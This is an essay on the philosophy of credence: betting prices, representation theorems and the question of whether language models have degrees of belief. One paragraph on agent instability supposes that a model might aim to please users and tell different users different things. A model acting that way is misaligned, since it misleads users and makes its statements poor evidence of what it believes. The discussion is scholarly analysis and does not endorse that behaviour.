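Even someone who bets willingly, for small stakes, on an event she can't influence may have a price that differs from her credence. Imagine a farmer who will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a drought this summer. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either kind of summer, her credence in a drought is 1/2. But a drought would ruin her harvest, and a dollar might then be worth twice as much to her as it would be after a good one. Write p for her credence in a drought and count the value of a dollar after a good harvest as 1 unit. Buying the ticket gains her 50 cents if there is a drought, which is worth 2 × 0.5 units, and costs her 50 cents otherwise, which is worth 0.5 units. The price is fair when these balance:

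p × 2 × 0.5 = (1 − p) × 0.5

This gives p = 1/3. An observer who sees only the price can't tell whether she gives a drought a probability of 1/2 and values money equally whatever the weather, or gives it a probability of 1/3 and values money more in a drought.

In general, if a dollar is worth k times as much when the event occurs, the fair price x satisfies

x/(1 − x) = k × p/(1 − p)

We can therefore infer only the product of her odds and k from the price. With a suitable k, any price strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any credence strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a price of 0.5 would fit a credence of 0.9 if money were worth a ninth as much to her when the event occurred as when it didn't. A ticket that pays out if everyone dies tomorrow is worth nothing, however likely the event.

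Replacing the price with a comparison between two tickets for the same prize does not help. Suppose the farmer, whose credence in a drought is 1/3, can choose between a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a drought and one that pays a dollar if a coin of known bias lands heads. A dollar is worth 2 units to her in a drought and 1 otherwise, so the drought ticket is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 of a unit. The average value of a dollar over both kinds of summer is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3, so the coin ticket is also worth 2/3 if the coin is fair. She is then indifferent between the tickets, exactly as if her credence in a drought were 1/2. The method only works if the prize is equally valuable whether or not the event occurs.

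New evidence doesn't distinguish the two possibilities either. If a forecast is four times as probable given a drought as given no drought, a credence of 1/2 rises to 0.8, and so does the price. A credence of 1/3 rises only to 2/3, but with k still at 2, the price also rises to 0.8.

### From preferences to probabilities

Ramsey's own remedy was to use preferences among outcomes of any kind instead of money. He starts with a proposition that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a week in Rome to a week at home. If she is indifferent between "Rome if heads, home if tails" and "home if heads, Rome if tails", her credence in heads must be 1/2, because otherwise she would prefer the option that she thought more likely to get her to Rome.

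An observer can then use the coin to measure her desires, giving Rome a value of 1 and home a value of 0. If she likes a guaranteed week in Paris as much as a coin toss between Rome and home, Paris is worth 0.5, and if she likes a guaranteed week in Leeds as much as a coin toss between Paris and home, Leeds is worth 0.25. To find her credence in another proposition q, the observer looks for a guaranteed outcome she values as much as "Rome if q, home if not". If that outcome is Leeds, her credence in q is 0.25.

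Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's representation theorem*, argues that we should read Ramsey's theorem as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief, and that in many ways nobody has improved on it. He distinguishes this problem from that of justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. Bradley reports that Ramsey only sketched his proof because he thought filling in the details would be like working out to seven decimal places a result valid only to two.

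Leonard Savage gave the most influential full version in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown how to derive utilities from preferences among gambles with known probabilities. Savage derived the probabilities as well. In his theory, states are ways the world might turn out, outcomes are what the agent ends up with, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. For the farmer, "irrigate" might yield a modest harvest in a drought and, otherwise, a good harvest minus the cost of the water.

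Savage's axioms constrain preferences among acts. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers f to g and g to h to prefer f to h. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts have the same outcome whenever there is no drought, the farmer's preference between them must depend only on what they yield in a drought, so changing the outcome they share cannot reverse it. When preferences satisfy all the axioms, Savage's theorem guarantees that there is a unique probability function p and a utility function u such that the agent prefers f to g exactly when f has the higher expected utility under p and u. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of its zero and unit.

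If the farmer would rather win a good prize on a drought than on an election result, an observer counts the drought as more probable for her. To put a number on that probability, he divides the possibilities into 100 parts that she would be equally happy to bet on, like tickets in a fair lottery. If she prefers betting on the drought to betting on any 33 of the parts, but prefers betting on any 34 of them to betting on the drought, her probability for a drought lies between 0.33 and 0.34. One of the axioms ensures that the observer can make the division as fine as he likes.

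This procedure again assumes that the prize is worth the same in every state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that the standard theorems therefore can't correctly represent agents whose utilities vary with the state, as ours arguably do. The farmer whose credence in a drought is 1/3 can satisfy every axiom, and the theorem then yields a probability of 1/2. Counting "a dollar in a drought" and "a dollar after a good harvest" as different outcomes to avoid this conflicts with Savage's need for acts that have the same outcome in every state, because no act can yield a dollar in a drought when there is no drought.

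The theorem covers only agents who satisfy the axioms. It proves that exactly one description of a certain kind fits such an agent, but not that this description is true of the agent's mind.

### Rival descriptions of the same preferences

Lyle Zynda, in "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000), showed that another kind of description fits just as well. Let p be the probability function that Savage's theorem provides, and define a rival function b = 9p + 1. It runs from 1, for a proposition the agent is certain is false, to 10, for one she is certain is true. It isn't a probability function, because its values for any proposition and its negation add up to 11, not the 10 it gives a certainty.

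An agent who multiplied utilities by b and added them up would not always make the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser. The choices would match if the agent instead multiplied the utility of each possible outcome by b − 1, added up the results, and picked the act with the highest total. Since b − 1 is 9p, this total is always nine times the expected utility, so both rules rank acts the same way.

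One can compare a sure gain of 0.5 units with a gamble that wins 3 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 1 unit.

| | Probability p, usual rule | Rival b, changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief in winning | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Degree of belief in losing | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Value of the gamble | 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 3.6 × 3 − 5.4 × 1 = 5.4 |
| Value of the sure gain | 0.5 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
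| Choice | Gamble | Gamble |

If the sure gain were 0.7 units, both rules would favour taking it. Under the first rule, the gain is worth 0.7 and the alternative 0.6. Under the second, they are worth 6.3 and 5.4. No choice can show which pair of function and rule the agent actually has.

Whether this matters depends on whether the two descriptions conflict or just use different units, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that anyone who thinks credences are real needs to say which, because otherwise it is unclear what the usual description in terms of probabilities means. There is good reason to think that 9p + 1 only changes the units. We can rewrite the Principal Principle so that someone who is sure of a 0.7 chance has a b of 7.3, and rewrite conditionalisation by replacing p with (b − 1)/9. Once we have translated every link in this way,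 the two descriptions make the same claims.

The farmer's case is different. If her credence in a drought is 1/3, she is more confident that a fair coin will land heads than that there will be a drought. If it is 1/2, she is equally confident of both. No change of units turns one of these states of mind into the other.

Zynda's response to the rivals, as Meacham and Weisberg present it, was to treat as real only what all descriptions of the same preferences have in common. Some rivals stretch the scale unevenly, so all that remains is order, such as the fact that someone thinks A is likelier than B. Meacham and Weisberg's example is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. They object that order alone is too little, because it leaves no fact about whether one person is more confident than another of the same proposition, or about how much likelier someone thinks one thing is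 than another. Yet people need hardly any thought to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, and rather more to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. This seems to be because the gap in confidence is much larger in the first choice.

### Being describable as having credences

Meacham and Weisberg also argue that being able to describe an agent as having certain credences doesn't show that it has them. They point out that a cash machine can be described as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her endangered, but he still prefers the plan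 that keeps her safe. The representation theorem, which is based on preferences, still assigns him his old credences and utilities.

A functionalist will doubt that Holmes could have Moriarty's credences if those credences don't influence his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this doubt and reply that it adds an assumption about how credences and preferences are connected, which the theorem doesn't contain. They argue that the assumption must be either an empirical claim or a matter of definition, and that it fails either way.

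The claim that people maximise expected utility conflicts with how they choose. Many shoppers will cross town to save 10 dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not to save 10 dollars on a 2,295-dollar computer. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) found patterns of choice that no assignment of utilities to sums of money can fit. Most of their subjects preferred a sure 2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. An expected-utility maximiser with this preference must also prefer a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 to a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, but most subjects chose the chance of 2,500 when offered those two gambles.

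If someone's choices don't seem to maximise utility, we can always make them fit by attributing more desires to the person, such as a love of bargains. Utility then becomes whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximise it is no longer interesting.

Weaker versions of the claim have their own problems. In one version, people maximise expected utility only approximately. Meacham and Weisberg cite several rival theories that predict choices better, and an approximate claim no longer gives an exact definition of credence. In another version, the theorem describes the credences we would have if our preferences satisfied the axioms. Nobody has evidence about people with such preferences, there might be many different ways to satisfy the axioms, and the claim gives no information about the credences we have now.

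The remaining option is to define "degree of belief" as the number that the theorem yields. People who violate the axioms then have no degrees of belief. Everyone who has them maximises expected utility by definition, so it would make no sense to advise anyone to do so.

Meacham and Weisberg prefer to treat credence as a theoretical notion that we take from everyday talk of confidence and refine through psychological research. Their argument against using Savage's theorem as a definition is convincing, but choices can still be evidence about an agent's credences, alongside whatever else we know about the agent. Keeling and Street make a related point about researchers who attribute credences to language models. If these researchers had Savage's notion in mind, they would cite consistent choices as evidence, but most of them cite the confidence that models report and how often models give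 each answer.

### Circles in the definition

An observer who gives up on defining credence by prices or preferences might turn back to its everyday links, but several of these lead to circular definitions. Chance is the clearest case, since Lewis used the Principal Principle to explain chance by how it should guide credence. Frequencies don't provide an independent definition of chance, because a fair coin can land heads 43 times in 100 tosses, and a coin that someone tosses once and then melts down can still be fair. If chance is whatever should guide credence, then defining credence as whatever chance should guide is circular.

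Evidence raises a similar difficulty, because what someone should conclude from an observation depends on her other credences. The doctor whose credence in an infection was 0.2 raised it to 0.5 after a positive test. Another doctor might start with the same 0.2 but be 90 per cent confident that the laboratory has swapped the labels for positive and negative. For her, a positive result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 if the patient is infected and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if not, so her credence should fall to about 0.08. An observer has to know some of her credences already to judge whether she has responded correctly to the evidence.

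Preferences seem easier to observe than credences, but only if we equate them with behaviour. When someone reaches for the ticket on the left, she shows a preference for winning in a drought only if she believes that ticket wins in a drought and she wants the prize. If we instead treat a preference as wanting one thing more than another, as Meacham and Weisberg note some do, it is a kind of desire, and we cannot observe it any more directly than a credence.

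In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek examine accounts of credence based on betting and on preference, including those of Ramsey, de Finetti and Lewis, and find that all of them fail. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has no preferences but is still more confident of some things than of others. They conclude that we should stop trying to analyse credence in other terms and treat it as a primitive concept, one that our best theory of rational belief and decision uses without defining, much as geometry can use "point". The concept still has content, because the theory includes many claims about credences. This position is reasonable when applied to people, since we know from our own case what it is like to be unsure and have long practice in judging how confident others are. It provides little guidance on whether an unfamiliar kind of system has credences,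 because we can't assume that this practice carries over.

Functionalists accept that no one can define credence by itself but deny that the circularity is a problem. Lewis uses a Ramsey sentence to define credence and desire together, so neither has to come first. We can add chance as a third unknown, using standard cases such as coins and dice to help fix what it refers to. The monk is less of a problem for Lewis than for de Finetti, because for Lewis a state can count as a credence because of what it usually does in creatures of that kind, and most people do have preferences.

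Defining the terms together removes the circularity, but more than one pair of states may still fit the same behavior. The farmer's price gives only one equation, k × p/(1 − p) = 1, with two unknowns. The link between her credence and chance can supply a second. If she learns from a forecaster she trusts completely that the chance of a drought is 1/3, and has no other news about the weather, her credence should be 1/3. A fair price of 50 cents then implies that k is 2, and the observer can use that value to interpret her later prices, provided her need for money stays the same. The inference is sound only if she follows the Principal Principle, so it relies on her being reasonable in one respect in order to measure her in another. Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl rely on the same kind of assumption.

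### Credence as a thought about probability

Another strategy is to reduce credences to a kind of thought. On Lennertz's view, Amy's credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports that claim. He calls this the claim's evidential probability and treats it as objective. A thought about her own credence would make the definition circular, and it would be about her mind when it should be about the package.

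Lennertz cites complicated opinions as support for the view that probabilities are part of what people think. Amy might think it 50 per cent likely that the package has arrived if it is at least twice as likely that her mailman is back from vacation as that the post office lost the package. On this view, her opinion is just a thought with a complicated content. Otherwise, we seem to need a new kind of attitude for every such construction. The view could also explain why it is irrational to be 75 per cent confident both of a proposition and of its negation, since the two thoughts would have contradictory contents. This explanation only works if our everyday idea of evidential support obeys the probability axioms, which Lennertz acknowledges that critics dispute. Other critics doubt that young children and animals, who seem to have degrees of confidence, can think about probability.

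Lennertz sets out to answer an objection based on a case from Jason Konek. A well-informed mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical proposition is true. Amy can't tell whether the proposition is true, but she knows that her evidence settles the matter, because a perfectly rational person would be certain of the proposition or certain of its negation. She therefore believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, but it seems reasonable for her to be about 50 per cent confident that the package has arrived.

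Lennertz replies with Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. Accepting a claim means relying on it when deciding what to do in a particular context, without being committed to its truth. Amy can accept that the probability is 50 per cent while believing that it is either 0 or 1.

The reply may save the view, but it does not give an observer an independent way to find credences. The observer would have to establish that Amy accepts a claim about probability, and whether she accepts it depends partly on how it guides her actions. Lennertz himself says that his view is adequate only if a thought about probability has the same functional role as a credence. When a language model writes "there is a 50 per cent probability", we would still need to know whether it relies on that claim for anything else.

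### Unknown desires and unpaid bets

Some of these problems are the same for anything that might have credences. Zynda's rival function fits a language model's choices as well as it fits a person's, and in both cases it is harmless if it only changes the units. The circularity between credence and chance also arises for both people and language models.

Unknown desires are a much bigger problem when the subject is a model. An observer can guess that money matters more to the farmer after a bad harvest, because he knows what farmers need. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models share neither our evolutionary history nor our culture, and that it isn't clear they have preferences at all. Even a small unknown desire can distort the result. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that a claim is true, but training has also given it a slight aversion to gambling, which lowers the value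 it places on accepting any bet by 0.3 units. If it stands to lose 1 unit, it will accept only if the possible win r satisfies 0.6 × (r + 1) − 1 > 0.3, so r must be above about 1.17. An observer who doesn't know about the aversion will infer a credence of 1/(1.17 + 1), or about 0.46, and wrongly conclude that the model considers the claim more likely false than true.

The observer could make a person's aversion negligible by raising the stakes. But a model's bets usually pay nothing, so making the imaginary winnings ten times larger doesn't necessarily offer the model more of anything it wants. A person asked about an imaginary bet isn't paid either, but she can base her answer on her real desire for money.

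The same difficulty affects scoring rules, which economists use to reward honest reports. Under the Brier score, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose credence is 0.7 expects 79 cents if she reports 0.7, 75 cents if she reports 0.5 and 70 cents if she reports 1. The honest report always has the highest expected payment, so the rule works for people who want to maximise their expected wealth. The farmer with a credence of 1/3 in a drought would do best to report 1/2, because she gives extra weight to money she would receive in a drought. Researchers can tell a language model that it will be paid by this rule, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that it can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

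Interference takes a different form in a model. The offer of a bet is part of the text the model processes, so any instance that responds has already processed the offer. But each new conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of earlier prompts, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe. An experimenter can therefore offer two instances different bets without the first offer affecting the second response, whereas a person who has heard one offer can't return to her earlier state.

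## Philosophical positions on credences in language models

Bets and payments reveal little about a language model, so philosophers have looked for other reasons to think it has or lacks credences. Some examine what researchers mean when they call a model confident. Others start from the model's output probabilities, internal states, or overall behaviour.

### What researchers mean, and whether it is true

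Keeling and Street argue that when researchers say a model is 75 per cent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, they generally mean it literally. "Confident" can't just be shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also describe models as confident about propositions that have nothing to do with tokens, such as whether an inference is valid. Researchers also seem to mean more than that they can get a useful number out of the model, since the people who developed the methods for doing so often say they want models to be honest about their confidence and not just calibrated. That aim would make no sense if they thought models had no confidence to report.

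A claim can be meant literally and still be false, as chemists' claims about phlogiston were. Keeling and Street also acknowledge that some researchers attribute credences to language models only as shorthand.

Keeling and Street favour a mentalist reading of claims about models' credences, on which the claims describe states that help cause what a model does. Researchers have likened two models with equal scores to two students who choose the same exam answer but are not equally sure of it. They also say that confidence scores give them insight into how a model processes a question. A number that only summarised the model's choices, without causing any of them, could not give that insight.

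Keeling and Street consider an inference to the best explanation as an argument that language models have credences. Some models can navigate a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", and can then describe its layout. The best explanation may be that they have degrees of confidence about where things are. This argument has the same form as the well-known argument in the philosophy of science that physics could hardly predict so well if the unobservable things it describes did not exist.

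The inference is not conclusive, because the model might instead rely on statistical patterns in the way people write about rooms and directions. Experiments that recover the truth or falsity of statements from a model's internal activity strengthen the inference but don't settle it. Keeling and Street point out that desires could produce the same result, if the model wanted true things to be the case more than false ones. Also, a state that only sorted statements into true and false would be an all-or-nothing belief rather than a credence. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in language models are plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

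A defender could strengthen the inference by appealing to betting behavior instead of an ability like crossing a room, which someone could do with only all-or-nothing beliefs. Suppose a system accepts a bet at 4 to 1 and refuses it at 2 to 1, then accepts both after a little more evidence. That pattern is much harder to explain without degrees of confidence.

Finally, Keeling and Street claim that the usual measurements might miss a model's credences even if it has them. Any single stated probability depends partly on chance, and answer frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses. Credences apply to propositions, so researchers need a principle that connects them to the probabilities a model assigns to tokens.

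### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose such a principle, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. In the version they published in November 2025, they build it up from a simple idea: ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and take the probability of "Yes" as its credence in p. This number is too low, because the model can also agree by saying "Yeah" or "Indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, which gives the assent probability as(p), and do the same for all the ways of dissenting, which gives ds(p). Some probability still goes to replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the topic. To set these aside, they define the credence as the share of assent within assent and dissent together:

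cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to "Yes", 0.12 to other forms of assent, 0.08 to "No" and 0.20 to refusals. Its total probability of assent is 0.72, so its credence, excluding refusals, is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. A researcher who doesn't want to list every form of assent can use only "Yes" and "No", which here gives 0.60/(0.60 + 0.08), or about 0.88.

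The definition doesn't guarantee coherence. By this formula, a model might have a credence of 0.9 in p and, when asked about not-p, a credence of 0.3 in not-p. Hofweber and colleagues want to allow this because they think a model can have credences and still be irrational.

Keeling and Street reject a principle of the same form. Their main objection is that the formula ignores words such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which express an opinion about p without plainly affirming or denying it. Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out deliberately. They argue that a model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and that we can't check whether it follows this rule if such replies help determine the credence. This is a good reason to leave them out, but the resulting credence can conflict with what the model usually says. For example, if a model gives a probability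 of 0.90 to "It is doubtful", 0.06 to "Yes" and 0.04 to "No", the formula gives it a credence of 0.6 in p, although it will nearly always reply that p is doubtful.

The formula's result also depends on wording. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" are equivalent questions, but a model can give them different probabilities, and the formula favours one wording without justification. Averaging over many wordings would treat them equally. In response to a similar suggestion, Keeling and Street argue that we would still need a reason to think the resulting number tracks the model's credence.

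A stronger test of the proposal is whether a model with a score of 0.9 resists contrary evidence more than one with a score of 0.6. Hofweber and colleagues say that stronger beliefs are harder to give up when faced with such evidence, but nothing in the formula ensures that this holds for higher scores. If it doesn't, the score measures the model's readiness to say yes rather than the strength of its belief.

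### Which models fall under rational norms

The formula yields a number for any language model, so Hofweber and colleagues need a separate argument about which models have beliefs. On their view, a belief is defective if it is false, which sets belief apart from merely carrying information or representing the world. Tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife, but the snow knows nothing about it. Imagination represents the world, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake if she isn't one, as she would have if she believed it.

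A model trained only on internet text, which they call a pre-trained model, fails this requirement. Its internal states are supposed to help it predict text, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better. They therefore call such models arational, meaning that rational norms don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Those norms do apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational.

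Later training can make truth the standard for a model's internal states if developers reward truthful answers, connect the model to the world through a camera, or choose its training text because it is true. Hofweber and colleagues hold these models to coherence norms, which forbid believing both a proposition and its negation and require credences to obey the probability axioms.

The argument for the second norm comes from the philosopher James Joyce. Inaccuracy can be measured as the sum of the squared errors used in the Brier score, so a lower total is better. If a model has a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed the film and 0.6 that he did not, its total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would total only 0.50 either way. Joyce proved in 1998 that for every set of credences that breaks the axioms, another set obeys them and is more accurate whatever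 is true. If the goal is accuracy, this is a reason for a model's credences to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise the objection that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which isn't always what is true. A more serious problem is the assumption that a training target determines what a state is for. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, whether or not their opinions are true, yet people have beliefs. If states that arose because they helped organisms reproduce can be beliefs, we need a further argument to show that states that arose because they helped a model predict can't be.

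Hofweber and colleagues also deny that norms for updating apply to present models, because they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive. This seems too strict, since they accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user who types in a test result is telling the model something. If updating norms don't apply, the consequences are larger than they suggest, because on a definition like Lewis's, a state that has no proper response to evidence isn't a credence.

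Even when a model is subject to coherence norms, its contradictions are hard to interpret. Unlike people, who learn from a world without contradictions, models learn from text that is full of them. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to be rational, or it may have accurately learned the contradictions in its training text. To distinguish these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on text whose consistency the experimenter controls.

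### Looking for the state itself

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the network, where researchers can observe and change every number. They propose four conditions for judging whether something found there is worth treating as a belief.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about simple, settled matters, such as the capital of France. If beliefs explain why a model performs well, many of them must be true. This condition differs from Lewis's Principle of Charity, which requires only that beliefs be reasonable given the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy because it is easier to test, though they accept that reasonableness might suit a model whose training text was unusual. For example, a model trained only on false histories could have reasonable beliefs and still fail the accuracy condition.

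Coherence requires that the state roughly obey logic and the probability axioms. The state should also give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should cover combinations of statements. A researcher can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1.

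Uniformity requires that the same kind of internal state represent a model's credences on every subject, so that a researcher who identifies that state using statements about cities can also use it to measure credences in statements about plants.

The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If a researcher alters the state to mark "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper, the state was guiding the advice. This condition is the hardest to check because a belief's effect depends on the system's goals. For example, true beliefs help both a liar and an honest adviser, who use them to say opposite things.

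None of the conditions is enough alone. The properties "most Westerners believe it" and "anyone can verify it online" match "it is true" on nearly every statement a researcher can use as a test, so a state that tracked either one instead of truth would appear accurate. Many such properties are also coherent.

Uniformity faces a different objection. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a practical requirement, and whether a model meets it depends on the tools researchers have. A better tool might reveal a common pattern in states that had looked unrelated. If uniformity is part of what makes a state a belief, the model's state would then become more belief-like without any change in the model. It makes better sense to treat uniformity as evidence that researchers have found the right state. Herrmann and Levinstein can partly accept this, since they grant that a model might track the truth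 piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense without a single state that represents them.

The four conditions cover the action part of the definition better than the parts about evidence and chance. None of the conditions deals specifically with known chances, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. They observe that a model can pick up new information within a conversation, so a researcher could add a condition about how the model updates its beliefs during one.

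### Interpreting what a model does

A model could represent the world in detail but not use those representations in the ways that having beliefs requires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore ask separately whether models represent the world and whether they are disposed to act. They are confident that models represent the world. They test language models against five conditions from the philosophical literature: the internal states should carry information, cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could then tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

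They are undecided about action. Part of the difficulty is what the two main theories of belief require. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, think that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, think that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, and that its internal make-up matters only indirectly. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* On this view, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together, because neither explains an action without the other.

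Suppose a coding agent built on a language model runs every test after rewriting a payment system but none after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment. An interpretationist can explain this by saying that the agent wants the program to work and is less sure of the first change than of the second. Goldstein and Levinstein find that coding agents, which break a goal into steps, write code and revise their plans when tests fail, invite this kind of explanation far more than a chatbot that answers single questions does.

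They also explain why such cases are uncertain. The user sets the agent's goals, the agent often starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour reflects several layers of training and instruction that may not produce a single set of desires. They consider instability the most serious threat. If a small change of wording makes a model act quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as steps towards a single goal. One possible reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different users different things. This reply allows the model to have beliefs, but it makes the model's statements poor evidence of them.

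In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends another view on which internal design doesn't matter. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is just someone disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever kind of brain produces the pattern. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, avoid buying them, wince at the sight of them, and so on.

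Because some of these dispositions are dispositions to have conscious experiences, Schwitzgebel thinks that a system with no experiences could be at best a borderline believer. For practical purposes, he introduces belief*, with an asterisk, which requires only the behavioural part. A language model believes* a proposition if it

- consistently affirms the proposition when asked,
- often brings it up, or something consistent with it, where it is relevant,
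- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps doing so unless it meets contrary evidence.

In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave the wrong atomic number for iron, then listed the elements correctly and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that models of that time had no stable belief* on such questions, but probably did believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Later models may do better on the periodic table, in which case they would have more beliefs* under this account.

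His conditions are for all-or-nothing belief, but we could adapt them. A model with a credence* of 0.7 would give roughly that figure however we phrased the question, and would hedge its conclusions and take risks accordingly.

David Chalmers describes a similar notion, quasi-belief, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). A system has a quasi-belief that p if an interpreter can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as believing that p, whether or not it really believes anything. Researchers can therefore use quasi-beliefs to predict and explain what models do while disagreeing about consciousness or the nature of belief.

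The usual objection to accounts based on behaviour is that they count too many systems as having beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg's cash machine behaves like a bank teller, and the hospital with separate systems for evidence, chances and treatment might, with enough engineering, behave like a careful doctor. Chalmers can accept this, because he doesn't claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Schwitzgebel replies that we care about what people believe because we care about what they will do, feel and infer, not about the machinery. His reply works well for everyday purposes, but less well for a researcher who wants to know whether a model's stated probability and its bets come from the same state, since that is a question about the machinery.

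### The sceptical case

Sceptics think that imitation of human text explains everything a language model does. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss a version of this view from Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They answer that this argument confuses a system's goal with its method. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, just as it helped our ancestors survive. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that a system with some grasp of physics can more easily predict the next word in a physics textbook.

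*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sceptical arguments into two kinds. Arguments of the first kind are based on models' failures. For example, a model that solves a problem but fails a slight variation of it may have memorised the answer without understanding the problem.

The reply is that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Models have struggled to count the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than as separate letters, which is a limit on their input more than on their reasoning. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the story is about Noah. This reply is sound for isolated failures, but it would be weak if a model's probabilities changed with nearly every change of wording, because there would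 then be few successes that the ability could explain.

The second kind of argument starts from how a model came to behave as it does. Sceptics argue that training on human text already explains the behaviour, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to the model. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument needs two more premises. The first is that the explanation from training competes with an explanation from beliefs. We can usually explain what a person does both by her neurons and by her beliefs, and sceptics would have to say why a computer is different. A system that only predicts the next token may also have to reason to predict what follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The second premise is that the explanation from training is better. It is simpler, but it fits whatever the model writes, so we can't use it to predict what the model will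 write.

They concede that the two explanations plausibly do compete in the case of consciousness. Human text is full of descriptions of experiences, so a model that learns from it will produce such descriptions whether or not it has any experiences. The same seems true of statements of confidence. People often write "I'm 90 per cent sure", and a model can learn where such phrases belong without being sure of anything. Keeling and Street set aside models' reports of their credences for this reason. So the reply to the sceptics defends the possibility that models have credences, but gives little support for inferring them from the probabilities that models state.

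Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute beliefs and desires to language models by default, provided that we understand these states in undemanding terms, but that we should be much more careful about attributing consciousness. Credence as Lewis defines it is undemanding in this sense, because it requires only a certain pattern of causes and effects.

### Who would hold the credence

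The word "model" could refer to three things in the claim that a model has a credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It could mean the weights, the fixed set of numbers that training produces and that every conversation shares. It could mean an instance, which is the weights together with one particular text. Or it could mean a persona, a character such as the helpful assistant or a pirate that a user asks the model to play. Chalmers, as well as Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, have written about which of these, if any, could have a mind. Chalmers argues against the weights and in favour of something closer to a single conversation.

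Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea in their other reply to the problem of instability. If a user asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, she may have dealt with two agents. The second wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry. Each agent could have stable beliefs and desires, even though the model as a whole does not.

Which disagreements count as inconsistencies depends on what we treat as the bearer of the credences. In the table, we assume that the evidence is the same throughout and that the same persona can appear in several conversations.

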